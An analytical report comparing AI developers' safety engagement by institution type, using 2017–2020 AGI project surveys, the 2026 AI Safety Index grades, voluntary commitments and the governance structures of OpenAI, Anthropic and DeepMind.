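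The evidence behind the "active" codes supports the same conclusion. For all four purely academic projects, that evidence is published research. The Leabra group, for example, had contributed to a paper with initial ideas for making brain-like AGI safer, and Pei Wang of the NARS project had written about how to manage an AGI's motivations to keep it under control.

The evidence is thinner for most of the nine active companies. DeepMind was collaborating with OpenAI on safety research, and GoodAI, a Czech company, reported a dedicated safety team. The other seven were coded as active mainly because of descriptions of their own products or intentions. New Sapience wrote that it had "thought deeply" about the risks and chosen a safer kind of design. Cyc was coded as active because its commercial partner's website said that the software gives reasons for its conclusions and that this leads to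 greater trust.

Outsiders can examine the argument in an academic paper, although a paper can have as little substance as a slogan and a company may do excellent work that it never publishes. The surveys' headline measure combines moderate and active projects, so it favours institutions that produce more interviews and mission statements.

### Humanitarian companies and humanitarian professors

Institutions and goals overlap, but the academic projects with humanitarian goals help to separate the effect of one from that of the other.

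| Purely corporate or academic projects | Engaged | Active only |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with a humanitarian goal | 14 of 24 (58%) | 8 of 24 (33%) |
| Companies without one | 5 of 18 (28%) | 1 of 18 (6%) |
| Academic projects with a humanitarian goal | 2 of 6 (33%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| Academic projects without one | 3 of 7 (43%) | 2 of 7 (29%) |

A humanitarian goal made a considerable difference to safety engagement among companies, but no visible difference among academic projects. For companies, the odds ratio for engagement is about 3.6 (p ≈ 0.07), and the gap remains when we count only active projects. This is the survey's best evidence for the original claim, though it supports a narrower version, that humanitarian companies pay more attention to safety than other companies do.

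The p-value is weak evidence, because anyone who tries enough subdivisions of 72 projects will find one that looks promising. Twelve of the 18 companies without a humanitarian goal had no identifiable goal at all, so the table mostly compares companies that described a mission with companies that described none. Only three companies (AIBrain, Microsoft Research AI and NNAISENSE) were pursuing AGI purely for knowledge, and of these only NNAISENSE was engaged with safety. Three is too few to tell whether a company devoted to knowledge would neglect safety.

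There are at least two explanations for why the goal might matter only in companies. One is that a founder can choose a company's mission, so a humanitarian goal may reflect a conviction that also makes the founder careful. A professor, by contrast, may mention benefits to society because research proposals are expected to have some. Blue Brain, for instance, is coded as humanitarian partly because its website lists medicine among the practical reasons to understand the brain. The other explanation is that the same person at a company may write both the paragraph about helping humanity and the one about safety, so the link may reflect how the company presents itself rather than how careful it is.

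### One page, two codes

The second explanation is hard to dismiss, because the coders often used the same text to judge a project's goal and its attention to safety. They did so, at least in part, for 9 of the 14 engaged humanitarian companies. They classified Vicarious, a San Francisco company, as engaged with safety because of a page setting out its principles, which they also cited as evidence of its humanitarian goal. For AGi3, they relied on one remark for the humanitarian goal and another for safety, made about thirty seconds apart in the same interview.

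A single sentence could sometimes support both a goal code and a safety code. GoodAI's mission statement promises to build safe AGI as quickly as possible, for humanity's sake and to learn about the universe. The statement covers safety, a humanitarian goal and an intellectualist goal, along with a desire for speed that might worry someone concerned about safety. LIDA, an academic project, was coded as humanitarian because one of its papers says that robots need ethics to keep their actions beneficial to humans. That is really a statement about safety, and the coders used the same paper as evidence that LIDA was active on safety.

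Two measurements taken from the same source can be correlated even if the things they are supposed to measure are not. Coders are more likely to find both a favourable goal and evidence of safety engagement on a long mission page than on a one-line website. The evidence would be better if different people coded goals and safety, using different documents.

This explanation has limits, however. If some projects wrote more about everything, those that stated no goal should also have said nothing about safety unusually often. Across the full list, they did so only slightly more often than the others, with 10 of 18 (56%) silent on safety compared with 28 of the 54 that stated a goal (52%). Shared sources probably exaggerate the association among companies, but the survey cannot show by how much.

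### What silence does to the comparison

The coders could find a position on safety for only 34 of the 72 projects, of which 30 were engaged and 4 were dismissive. The measure therefore mostly records whether a project had said anything identifiable about safety.

Corporate projects led only because the coders found a position for more of them. They found one for 23 of the 42 purely corporate projects (55%) but only 5 of the 13 purely academic ones (38%). All five of those academic projects were engaged with safety, compared with 19 of the 23 corporate ones. The four dismissive projects were all private companies. Three of them had humanitarian goals, but wanting to benefit humanity does not make people worry about AGI if they think it is harmless. One of the four was Sanctuary AI, whose co-founder Suzanne Gildert said she did not see AGI as a threat to humanity. Another was Numenta's HTM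 project, whose leader, Jeffrey Hawkins, said much the same about machine intelligence.

The true shares depend on how many of the silent projects paid attention to safety. If none did, the survey's figures of 38% for academic projects and 45% for corporate ones would stand. If all did, the academic share would rise to 100% and the corporate share to 90%, with only the four dismissive companies left out. The corporate range lies entirely within the academic one, so we can't tell from the data which type of institution was more careful without assuming what silence means.

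Silence may not mean the same thing at every institution, because academics may put their views on safety in papers that coders miss. Baum found no position on safety for Leabra in 2017 because he had overlooked one such paper, and the correction in 2020 moved Leabra from silent to engaged. In a group of 13, reclassifying one project changes the share by almost eight percentage points, which is more than the entire gap of under seven points between companies and universities.

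### Does size predict better?

Larger projects have more staff to assign to safety and more outsiders asking about it, so size might predict engagement better than institution type does. The survey contains 19 medium or larger projects (roughly 15 or more full-time staff).

| Safety code | Purely corporate | Purely academic | Other or mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active (7) | Cyc, DeepMind, GoodAI, Vicarious | LIDA | OpenAI, OpenCog |
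| Moderate (2) | CommAI, NNAISENSE | None | None |
| Dismissive (1) | Sanctuary AI | None | None |
| Unspecified (9) | Graphen, Microsoft Research AI, Uber AI Labs | ACT-R, Blue Brain, Human Brain Project | Research Center for Brain-Inspired Intelligence, SingularityNET, Soar |

Nine of the 19 larger projects were engaged (47%), compared with 21 of the 53 smaller ones (40%). The odds ratio is about 1.4 and the p-value about 0.6, so size is no more useful than institution type for predicting engagement. Size predicts dedicated effort a little better. Seven of the larger projects were active (37%), compared with 11 of the smaller ones (21%), but the p-value is about 0.22, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

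The corporate lead comes from the larger projects, where 6 of 10 companies were engaged with safety, compared with 1 of 4 academic projects. Among the smaller projects, companies had no lead, with 13 of 32 engaged (41%) compared with 4 of 9 academic projects (44%). The figure for larger academic projects depends heavily on two brain-simulation projects in Lausanne, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, neither of which had an identifiable position on AGI safety.

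The two Lausanne projects arguably don't belong in the comparison. Blue Brain's stated aim was to build detailed digital reconstructions of the mouse brain, and its team might reasonably see AGI safety as outside its field. Without the two projects, the academic share would be 5 of 11, or 45%, the same as for companies. But they were two of the four largest projects in the survey, and the other two, DeepMind and OpenAI, were both active on safety. If we care about where most of the staff and money were in 2020, the original claim looks better supported than the overall percentages suggest, but the evidence for it is then only four organisations.

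Openness was another possible predictor. Ben Goertzel's preference for open-source development implies that open projects should be more careful than closed corporate ones, and the data weakly support this. Of the 33 projects with openly available code, 16 were engaged with safety (48%), compared with 10 of the 28 purely corporate projects that made no code available (36%). Here too, the difference may reflect how much projects disclose, since people who publish their code probably publish more about their work in general.

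The surveys give equally weak support to the fear that military backing leads projects to neglect safety. Three of the nine projects with military connections were engaged with safety (33%), compared with 27 of the other 63 (43%). One more engaged project among the nine would have erased the difference. Most of these connections were grants for basic research, so they are a poor test of what would happen if a military tried to build AGI for strategic advantage.

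Because these predictors were weak, a regulator in 2020 would have done best to ask each of the larger projects what it was doing about safety rather than try to predict it. There were only 19 such projects, so asking would have been quicker than debating whether companies or universities were more careful in general. Fitzgerald and colleagues also suggest that policymakers may do well to concentrate on the larger projects.

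### The case for asking them

Fitzgerald and colleagues warn that their reliance on public data may exaggerate the neglect of safety, because some projects may work on it privately. They think it quite likely that many projects share similar goals and concerns but haven't published them, given how much researchers, funders and institutions overlap.

Even so, they describe the data as "strongly suggestive of widespread neglect". That is a defensible guess about the field as a whole, because most projects had published nothing on safety that the coders could find, and a group doing serious work on safety would usually have some reason to mention it. The guess doesn't help much in comparing institutions, though, because a small difference in publishing habits could produce a gap of under seven points.

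For that comparison, the recommended interviews would have been manageable in 2020, with 8 silent academic projects and 19 silent companies to contact. But people who write reassuring web pages can also give reassuring answers in interviews, so it would help to ask for specifics, such as who works on safety, what they have tested, and whether the project has ever delayed or dropped something because of their findings.

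## Do today's leading AI companies differ in safety engagement by type?

Since 2020, the most advanced AI work has moved almost entirely into companies, many of them new. The list that Fitzgerald and colleagues compiled that year contains no project at Amazon or Alibaba, which both now train large AI models. Of the nine companies in the most detailed current rating of AI developers, only Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta (then Facebook) had a project on the 2020 list. Anthropic, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek did not exist yet.

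The two academic brain simulations that ranked among the four largest projects in 2020 have ended. The Human Brain Project finished in 2023, after ten years of European Union funding, and left behind EBRAINS, an online collection of data and tools for neuroscientists. Blue Brain finished at the end of 2024, and a new nonprofit, the Open Brain Institute, took over its digital models of brain tissue. The other two of the four largest projects, DeepMind and OpenAI, are now among the leading developers. Universities and government bodies, including China's state laboratories, still do a lot of AI research, but companies train nearly all of the most capable models.

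Nearly all of these developers are companies, so institution type can't explain the differences among them. Their stated goals vary a little more. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Z.ai (a Chinese company also known as Zhipu) all say that their AI should benefit humanity. Meta and Mistral promise to make advanced AI available to everyone, which the 2020 coders would probably have called humanitarian too. The clearest exceptions are xAI, which says it wants to understand the universe, and DeepSeek, which presents AGI as a mystery to investigate out of curiosity.

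The surveys' measure of safety engagement would also distinguish very few of these companies from the rest. Five of the nine have published rules for managing dangerous capabilities, and Z.ai and Alibaba have dedicated safety teams. Mistral's leaders play down the danger, but the company has signed an international safety pledge, and Facebook's CommAI project was rated "moderate" in 2020 on similar grounds. DeepSeek may be the only company that the coders would have counted as not engaged. Eight of the nine would then count as engaged, compared with 30 of 72 projects in 2020. Comparing today's companies therefore requires measuring how much each one does on safety.

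### How the AI Safety Index grades a company

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) attempts such a measure. The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and it published the fourth edition of the Index in July 2026. The Index has 37 indicators in six domains:

- Risk assessment (6 indicators) covers tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, and outsiders' access to models before release.
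- Current harms (9) covers scores on safety benchmarks, privacy, watermarking, military use, and the company's record of serious incidents.
- Safety frameworks (4) covers the quality of a company's published rules for managing severe risks.
- Existential safety (4) covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and research towards that end.
- Governance and accountability (4) covers legal structure and the treatment of whistleblowers.
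- Information sharing (10) covers openness about models and incidents, voluntary commitments, and lobbying on safety laws.

Staff at the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on each indicator up to 3 June 2026, mostly from the companies' own documents, research papers and news reports. They also sent each company a 35-question survey about matters that companies seldom disclose. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it.

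Seven outside experts then graded the evidence. They include Stuart Russell, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley; David Krueger, a machine learning researcher at the University of Montreal; and Yi Zeng of Renmin University of China. Each reviewer gave every company a letter grade in each domain that matched the reviewer's expertise. The grading scales describe absolute standards, so in principle every company could get an A.

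The letter grades correspond to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. A company's score in a domain is the average of the reviewers' grades, and its overall score is the average of its six domain scores. Each domain counts equally, however many indicators it has. A company could therefore improve its overall score by watermarking its images or publishing more about its models, without becoming better at preventing a catastrophe.

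The reviewers could weigh the indicators within a domain as they liked. One might give most weight to a company's research and another to its plans. The Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how much the reviewers agreed. Small differences in score, such as the one between Z.ai's 0.88 and Alibaba's 0.87, therefore mean very little.

No company scored higher than Anthropic's 2.66 (C+). OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) each got a C, Meta got a D+ (1.32), Z.ai and Alibaba each got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The accompanying text lists OpenAI's grade as a C+ in one place, but a C fits the way the scorecard converts the other companies' scores.

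### Grades for existential safety

The companies did worst in the existential safety domain, which comes closest to what the earlier surveys were meant to measure. Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six an F. According to The Independent, no company scored above a D in the previous edition, from December 2025, and five failed.

On the reviewers' scale, a D means vague or incomplete plans for keeping AI under control, and an F means no credible strategy. The reviewers found that even the top three companies had "no explicit safety strategy". Those three scored higher because they had done more research on the problem and given more support to outside researchers.

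The reviewers also questioned the companies' research methods. One objected to relying on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, because finding a dangerous tendency does not prevent it from causing harm. Another doubted that a model's written reasoning reveals how it reached an answer. Companies have published extensively in both areas, so a reviewer with more faith in these methods might have graded the leaders much higher.

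The six companies with an F differ considerably. Meta had begun to engage with extreme risks, and its framework contains provisions on loss of control. Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. No other company in the Index had a corporate leader sign it. But the reviewers thought Z.ai's strategy amounted to waiting for government instructions, which they called "complete passivity". Mistral releases models that anyone can download and study, which gives safety researchers unusually deep access, yet its leaders have sometimes dismissed the risk altogether.

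Zhang's signature would have been enough for an "engaged" code in 2020, but it had little visible effect on Z.ai's grade. The two measures can therefore give opposite impressions of the same company.

### Promises made in Seoul, Brussels and Washington

Companies have also made voluntary commitments that outsiders can check without relying on a panel's judgement. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers agreed to publish frontier safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The frameworks were due before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

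Seven of the nine companies in the Index signed. By June 2026, five of those seven had published a framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Z.ai and Mistral had signed but not published one, and DeepSeek and Alibaba had not signed. Microsoft and Amazon, which the Index does not rate, both signed and published frameworks in 2025.

A company can publish a safety framework that hardly restricts it. The reviewers gave xAI's framework a D, one step above the D- that Alibaba received without publishing one. They noted that xAI had not said who decides whether to release a model that crosses a danger threshold, which leaves the thresholds "effectively non-binding". OpenAI's leaders can overrule the company's own Safety Advisory Group. Google DeepMind had not made clear which internal body could stop a release, and Meta's framework gives the board no power over deployment. Anthropic's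 framework was the most detailed. It has a named officer responsible for it and outside checks on whether the company follows its procedures, but the reviewers still wanted measurable thresholds.

These weaknesses appear at both listed and private companies, and at companies with very different missions. The frameworks may be similar because the companies faced the same problem. A rule firm enough to reassure outsiders could also force a company to delay a valuable product.

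The companies also responded differently to the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a set of voluntary guidelines that developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral signed the whole Code, as did Microsoft and Amazon. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign. The three Chinese companies have taken no public position.

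Signing is a poor guide to how a company does on the other measures. Mistral signed every chapter but has the lowest score in the Index and no published framework, while Meta refused to sign but has a framework and ranks fourth. Signing also reflects a company's legal strategy and where it does business. A European company has particular reasons to cooperate with European regulators, and a company that declines to sign must still obey the Act. xAI's partial signature covers the chapter most relevant to catastrophic risk, so counting chapters would understate its commitment on that subject.

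The White House had obtained an earlier set of voluntary commitments from AI companies, beginning in July 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on how well their publicly disclosed behaviour matched those commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it, with an average score of 17%.

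Low scores for security are hard to interpret because companies may withhold details of their defences that could help an attacker. The Future of Life Institute left spending on securing model weights out of its indicators because companies rarely disclose it. We can learn little from the White House study about the companies at the bottom of the Index, because xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai had not made the commitments.

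### Listed and private companies

The surveys' distinction between public (listed) and private corporations still divides the leading developers into two sizeable groups. Either group could plausibly engage more with safety. Shareholders may press a listed company for quick profits, but listed companies also have compliance departments, disclosure duties and older businesses to protect. A private company can wait longer for a return, or do whatever its founder wants.

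The table gives each company's ownership in early June 2026, when the Index stopped collecting evidence. The goals briefly paraphrase how the companies describe themselves. The goal listed for Alibaba is the parent group's, so the 2020 coders would have ignored it.

| Developer | Institution type | Stated goal | Index score | Existential safety | Framework promised at Seoul | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
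| Anthropic | Private | AI for humanity's long-term benefit | 2.66 | D+ | Published | Signed |
| OpenAI | Private, under nonprofit control | AGI that benefits all of humanity | 2.28 | D+ | Published | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | Listed, as part of Alphabet | AI that benefits humanity | 2.01 | D | Published | Signed |
| Meta | Listed | Personal superintelligence for everyone | 1.32 | F | Published | Declined |
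| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Listed | AGI that benefits humanity | 0.88 | F | Signed, not published | No position |
| Alibaba | Listed | Making business easier | 0.87 | F | Did not sign | No position |
| xAI | Private, owned by SpaceX | Understanding the universe | 0.65 | F | Published | Safety chapter only |
| DeepSeek | Private | Understanding AGI | 0.47 | F | Did not sign | No position |
| Mistral | Private | Advanced AI for everyone | 0.33 | F | Signed, not published | Signed |
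| Microsoft | Listed | Empowering people and organisations | No rating | No rating | Published | Signed |
| Amazon | Listed | Useful AI for customers | No rating | No rating | Published | Signed |

The four publicly listed companies with a rating have an average score of 1.27, and the five private ones average 1.28. Scores vary far more within each group. The listed companies range from 0.87 to 2.01, and the private ones from 0.33 to 2.66, the lowest and highest scores in the Index.

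The result depends slightly on how we classify Z.ai, which listed its shares in Hong Kong only in January 2026. If we count it as private, the listed companies score higher, by 1.40 to 1.21, but ownership still accounts for only about 1% of the variation in scores (the between-group share of the total squared deviation from the mean). If we count it as listed, that share is practically zero.

Differences between the groups could cancel out in an overall average, so the next table compares the groups in each domain. Its figures are new calculations from the published letter grades, and the brackets give the lowest and highest grade in each group.

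| Domain | Listed companies | Private companies |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 0.90 (F to C+) | 1.06 (F to C+) |
| Current harms | 1.53 (D- to C) | 1.08 (F to B-) |
| Safety frameworks | 1.28 (D- to C) | 1.20 (F to B-) |
| Existential safety | 0.25 (F to D) | 0.52 (F to D+) |
| Governance and accountability | 0.93 (F to C-) | 1.00 (F to B) |
| Information sharing | 1.50 (D to B-) | 1.68 (D- to B+) |

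The largest gap is in current harms, where the listed companies lead by about half a grade. One cause is xAI's F, which reflects reports that people used its chatbot, Grok, to produce sexual images of others, including minors. In existential safety, the private companies lead because two of the five received a D+, while one of the four listed companies received a D. Neither gap is convincing evidence that ownership affects grades, because changing one company's grade would remove much of it.

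Private and listed companies have also changed in the same direction. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed bans on military uses of their AI and weakened their pledges to pause development at certain danger levels. Two of these companies are private and two are listed, so ownership can't explain the shift.

Some companies' grades changed while their type stayed the same. Meta rose from a D to a D+ and from sixth place to fourth between December 2025 and July 2026. The reviewers noticed a change in its attitude to the risks of advanced AI after it reorganised its leadership. Over the same period, xAI fell from a D to an F. It was private throughout, although SpaceX bought it in February. Seven months is too short to establish a trend, but these cases show that a label such as "listed company" does not always reflect changes that an outsider would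 care about.

Stated goals predict safety engagement a little better. If we count Meta and Mistral as humanitarian, the six humanitarian companies average 1.58, compared with 0.56 for xAI and DeepSeek, the two that describe AGI mainly as a route to knowledge. This matches Baum's 2017 claim, but the second group has only two companies, and the humanitarian companies' grades in the Index vary widely, with Mistral scoring below both xAI and DeepSeek.

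### Does the Index measure safety or disclosure?

The most serious objection to these comparisons is that the Index may reward companies for publishing, especially the kind of material that one community of safety researchers likes to read. The Index bases its grades largely on public policies, research, news reporting and company disclosures, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), so a careful company that publishes little would do badly.

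The whistleblowing scores show how this can happen. Staff at the Future of Life Institute rated each company's policy from 0 to 10 on 29 points, and gave a zero wherever they had no information. Google has not published a whistleblowing policy like Anthropic's and OpenAI's, but because it described its policy in the survey, it scored 5.6, compared with 5.7 for Anthropic and 5.4 for OpenAI. Mistral says it has a formal policy but has neither published it nor answered the survey. It scored 0.5, though its policy could deserve any score on the scale.

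All five companies that answered the survey also rank above all four that did not in the overall ranking. If answering were unrelated to the scores, this would happen less than 1% of the time, though fifth and sixth place are only 0.01 points apart. Answering is one of the 37 indicators, but one indicator can't account for the 1.25-point gap between the two groups' averages. The companies that answered may have had more to report, or the reviewers may have given them credit for practices that the others have but don't disclose.

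xAI's fall has the same ambiguity. It had submitted a response for the December edition but not for July's, so some of its lost marks could reflect lost information. The incidents involving Grok are public, however, and so is the text of xAI's framework, so missing information is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The current harms domain depends least on what companies choose to say, because it includes four sets of benchmarks on which outsiders test the models directly, as well as public records of incidents. Overall, the five American-owned companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74, a gap of more than a full grade. In current harms, the averages are 1.48 and 1.37, so the gap almost disappears. Z.ai and Alibaba both received a C- in that domain, well above Meta's D-.

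So the low overall scores of Chinese companies may be due in large part to what they publish in the other domains. But the benchmarks mostly test whether a model refuses harmful requests, answers honestly and behaves fairly. A model could pass them all even if its developer had no plan for controlling a much more capable successor. Large American companies also attract more lawsuits and press attention, which may lower their grades for incidents. The comparison therefore supports the objection but doesn't show that Chinese companies are equally careful about preventing catastrophe.

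The complaint about community also has some basis. Russell and Krueger have both warned publicly about extreme risks from AI, and another reviewer, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. The Future of Life Institute included existential safety even though it acknowledges that leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address it. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which the institute itself arranged.

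Other ratings are not fully independent of the Index. The Index takes its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, a nonprofit that publishes its own ranking of those frameworks, and some of its data on companies' research from AI Lab Watch, a website run by Zach Stein-Perlman. If several ratings put Anthropic ahead, that may be partly because they apply the same criteria to the same documents.

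The Index concedes much of this, acknowledging that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, that it has to assume official reports are truthful, and that reviewers' backgrounds inevitably shape their judgements. It responds that it chose indicators on which it could identify meaningful differences, and used the survey to let companies fill the gaps. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), which announced the previous edition, called five companies' participation a win for transparency. The project aims partly to encourage disclosure, because the organisers hope that visible comparisons will put pressure on companies to improve.

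The reviewers received a summary of Chinese rules for each domain, intended to make the comparison with China fairer. It explained that companies there may make fewer voluntary promises because regulators already tell them what to do. For example, Chinese developers must file details of their algorithms and carry out security assessments before releasing some services. But the summary also says that no binding national rule in China explicitly addresses the risks of the most advanced AI. Obeying the law therefore doesn't replace a company's own plan for those risks, and Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek all received an F in that area.

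The reply is a reasonable defence of the Index as a public scorecard. If a company wants outsiders to trust it with a dangerous technology, they can fairly ask it to show its work and mark it down if it won't. Simple favouritism is also unlikely, since the leaders got low marks and the reviewers described Anthropic and OpenAI as "racing towards recursive self-improvement", the point at which AI systems build their own successors. But the order could still be wrong, because a panel could grade all nine companies harshly and still be kinder to those whose research it knows best.

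Disclosure is also an imperfect guide to what happens inside a company. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that frontier laboratories are disclosing less, and that independent tests do not always confirm what developers report. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* cautions that the scores do not certify how safely any model performs in use, and says they are more useful for judging a supplier's governance. The Safety Index is more informative about companies that have answered its questions than about those that have said almost nothing.

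Differences in disclosure should matter less among the companies that answered the survey. In that group, the private companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, average 2.47, and the listed ones, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai, average 1.40. Among the companies that did not answer, however, Alibaba, the only listed one, scored 0.87, while the three private ones average 0.48. A general effect of private ownership should not change direction between the two groups. The private companies' lead in the first group comes from only two firms, and both are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose along with shareholders' interests.

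## Does nonprofit control or public-benefit status change a company's conduct?

The surveys' categories are too coarse to show whether legal form affects how carefully a company behaves. Under them, Anthropic was a private corporation until it listed its shares in November 2026 and has been a public corporation since. Neither category shows that it is a public benefit corporation or that a trust helps choose its board. The categories capture OpenAI's structure a little better, because the 2020 coders gave it two institution types, but the codes could not show that its nonprofit controls its business.

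### What each legal form does

Shareholders elect the directors of an ordinary American corporation, and the directors run it mainly for the shareholders' financial benefit. Founders who worry that this will lead to bad decisions about AI can change what the directors must consider, who appoints them, or both.

A nonprofit can make a profit but cannot distribute it to the people who control it. It can still pay salaries and own a business that has outside investors. Because a nonprofit has no shareholders to object if it neglects its purpose, a public official has that job. For OpenAI's nonprofit, a Delaware corporation, the official is Delaware's attorney general, who represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies those beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

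Delaware law requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. The law doesn't set how much weight each should get. Courts will accept the directors' decision if the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved it.

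Very few people can challenge that balance. The directors owe no duty to the intended beneficiaries, so a member of the public who thinks an AI company is endangering humanity cannot sue under this law. Shareholders can sue, but only if together they hold at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth of shares if that is less. They could also sue because they think the directors are sacrificing too much profit.

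Public-benefit status therefore mostly permits directors to weigh considerations other than shareholders' financial interests. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Twitter. He argues that even if Twitter's directors had distrusted Elon Musk, their duties to shareholders would have required them to accept his very high offer. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other considerations, but directors who wanted to sell could probably have done so under either form.

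Founders can also issue a special share that lets an outside trust or nonprofit appoint directors without having a financial stake in the company. This power is indirect, because the trust or nonprofit has to find directors who will act differently from the ones investors would have chosen. The power also depends on who picks the trustees.

### DeepMind asked after it had sold

Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and agreed to set up an ethics board as part of the deal, though it never disclosed the members. DeepMind's leaders then spent years trying to get more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had sought a legal structure like a nonprofit's, because they thought no single company should control the AI they hoped to build. Google had ended talks with them that spring.

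By then DeepMind's leaders had little to bargain with except the threat of leaving. Google owned the company, so any transfer of control needed its consent. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, and the combined unit now develops Gemini, Google's main family of commercial models. DeepMind's founders wanted a protective legal form but never got one. Their case will be useful when we try to separate the effect of a legal form from the effect of the beliefs of the people who choose it.

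### OpenAI from 2015 to 2023

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015, before it had anything to sell. Nobody could invest for a return, so it had to rely on donations. In 2019 it created a capped-profit arm that could take investors' money. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Someone who invested $10 million could receive $1 billion before the cap had any effect.

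The nonprofit's board kept legal control of the new arm. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI could therefore raise money without giving investors any say over who ran it.

OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman, the chief executive, on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the company but had no seat on the board and could not block the decision. At an ordinary company, directors who surprised their largest investor in this way could expect shareholders to replace them.

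Altman was back within five days. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. Many also had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging a sale of employee shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove Altman lost their seats. The board had the legal right to dismiss him under the nonprofit structure, but it couldn't make the staff stay.

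OpenAI's March 2024 summary of an outside law firm's review attributed Altman's removal to a breakdown in trust and said that it did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development, although people often describe it as a fight between safety and profit. The company published the summary after Altman had returned as chief executive, so it may be incomplete. Even so, the episode is better evidence about whether a nonprofit board can dismiss a popular chief executive than about whether it would stop the release of a dangerous model.

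### What the attorneys general secured

OpenAI later proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer oversee. It had a financial reason to hurry. SoftBank was leading a 2025 funding round of up to $40 billion, and it could cut its investment to as little as $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, began reviewing OpenAI's plans in October 2024. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), sent in mid-May, dismissed the petition as advancing "serious misconceptions", but the company had already announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The Delaware Department of Justice credits the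 change to pressure from the two attorneys general.

They let the restructuring go ahead in October 2025, subject to conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the fuller set, and the most important for safety are these:

- The nonprofit alone appoints the directors of the public benefit corporation, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, and may not consider shareholders' financial interests at all.
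- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair, initially Zico Kolter, may not be a director of the public benefit corporation, but may attend its board meetings and see its directors' papers.
- The nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or the loss of its power to appoint directors.

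The rule about safety decisions is much stricter than an ordinary public benefit corporation's duty because it forbids balancing safety against profit. Its weakness is that someone must decide whether a matter concerns safety. Launching a model in March instead of June is a commercial decision that may also affect safety, and directors who want to launch will have reasons to call it purely commercial.

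These conditions also mostly preserved existing powers. The nonprofit's board had given the committee its authority in September 2024, and the memorandum describes the committee's right to approve safety-related actions as "consistent with current practice". Preserving the committee was still an achievement, because without the conditions OpenAI might have moved it into the company or weakened it.

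The regulators protected the nonprofit's control over safety but let OpenAI remove its original cap on investors' returns. The nonprofit received a stake of about 26% in the new corporation in place of its claim on everything above the cap. Fortune (2025) reported that, as part of the restructuring, Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

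Critics doubted that this control meant much. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called it "illusory", arguing that the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. The events of 2023 are a partial counterexample, since the board overruled the business for a few days. But the two boards can still share most of their members, who would have to reverse their own decisions to overrule the company. Delaware required only two of the nonprofit's directors, including Kolter, to stay off the company's board, and gave OpenAI a year to arrange it.

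Elon Musk, a co-founder who had given OpenAI about $38 million, also tried to enforce its original purpose in court. He argued that its leaders had broken an understanding that it would remain a nonprofit for the public benefit. OpenAI replied that no such binding agreement existed. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat*, an Oakland jury took about two hours in May 2026 to find that he had sued too late. The judge adopted that finding and dismissed the case, and Musk said he would appeal.

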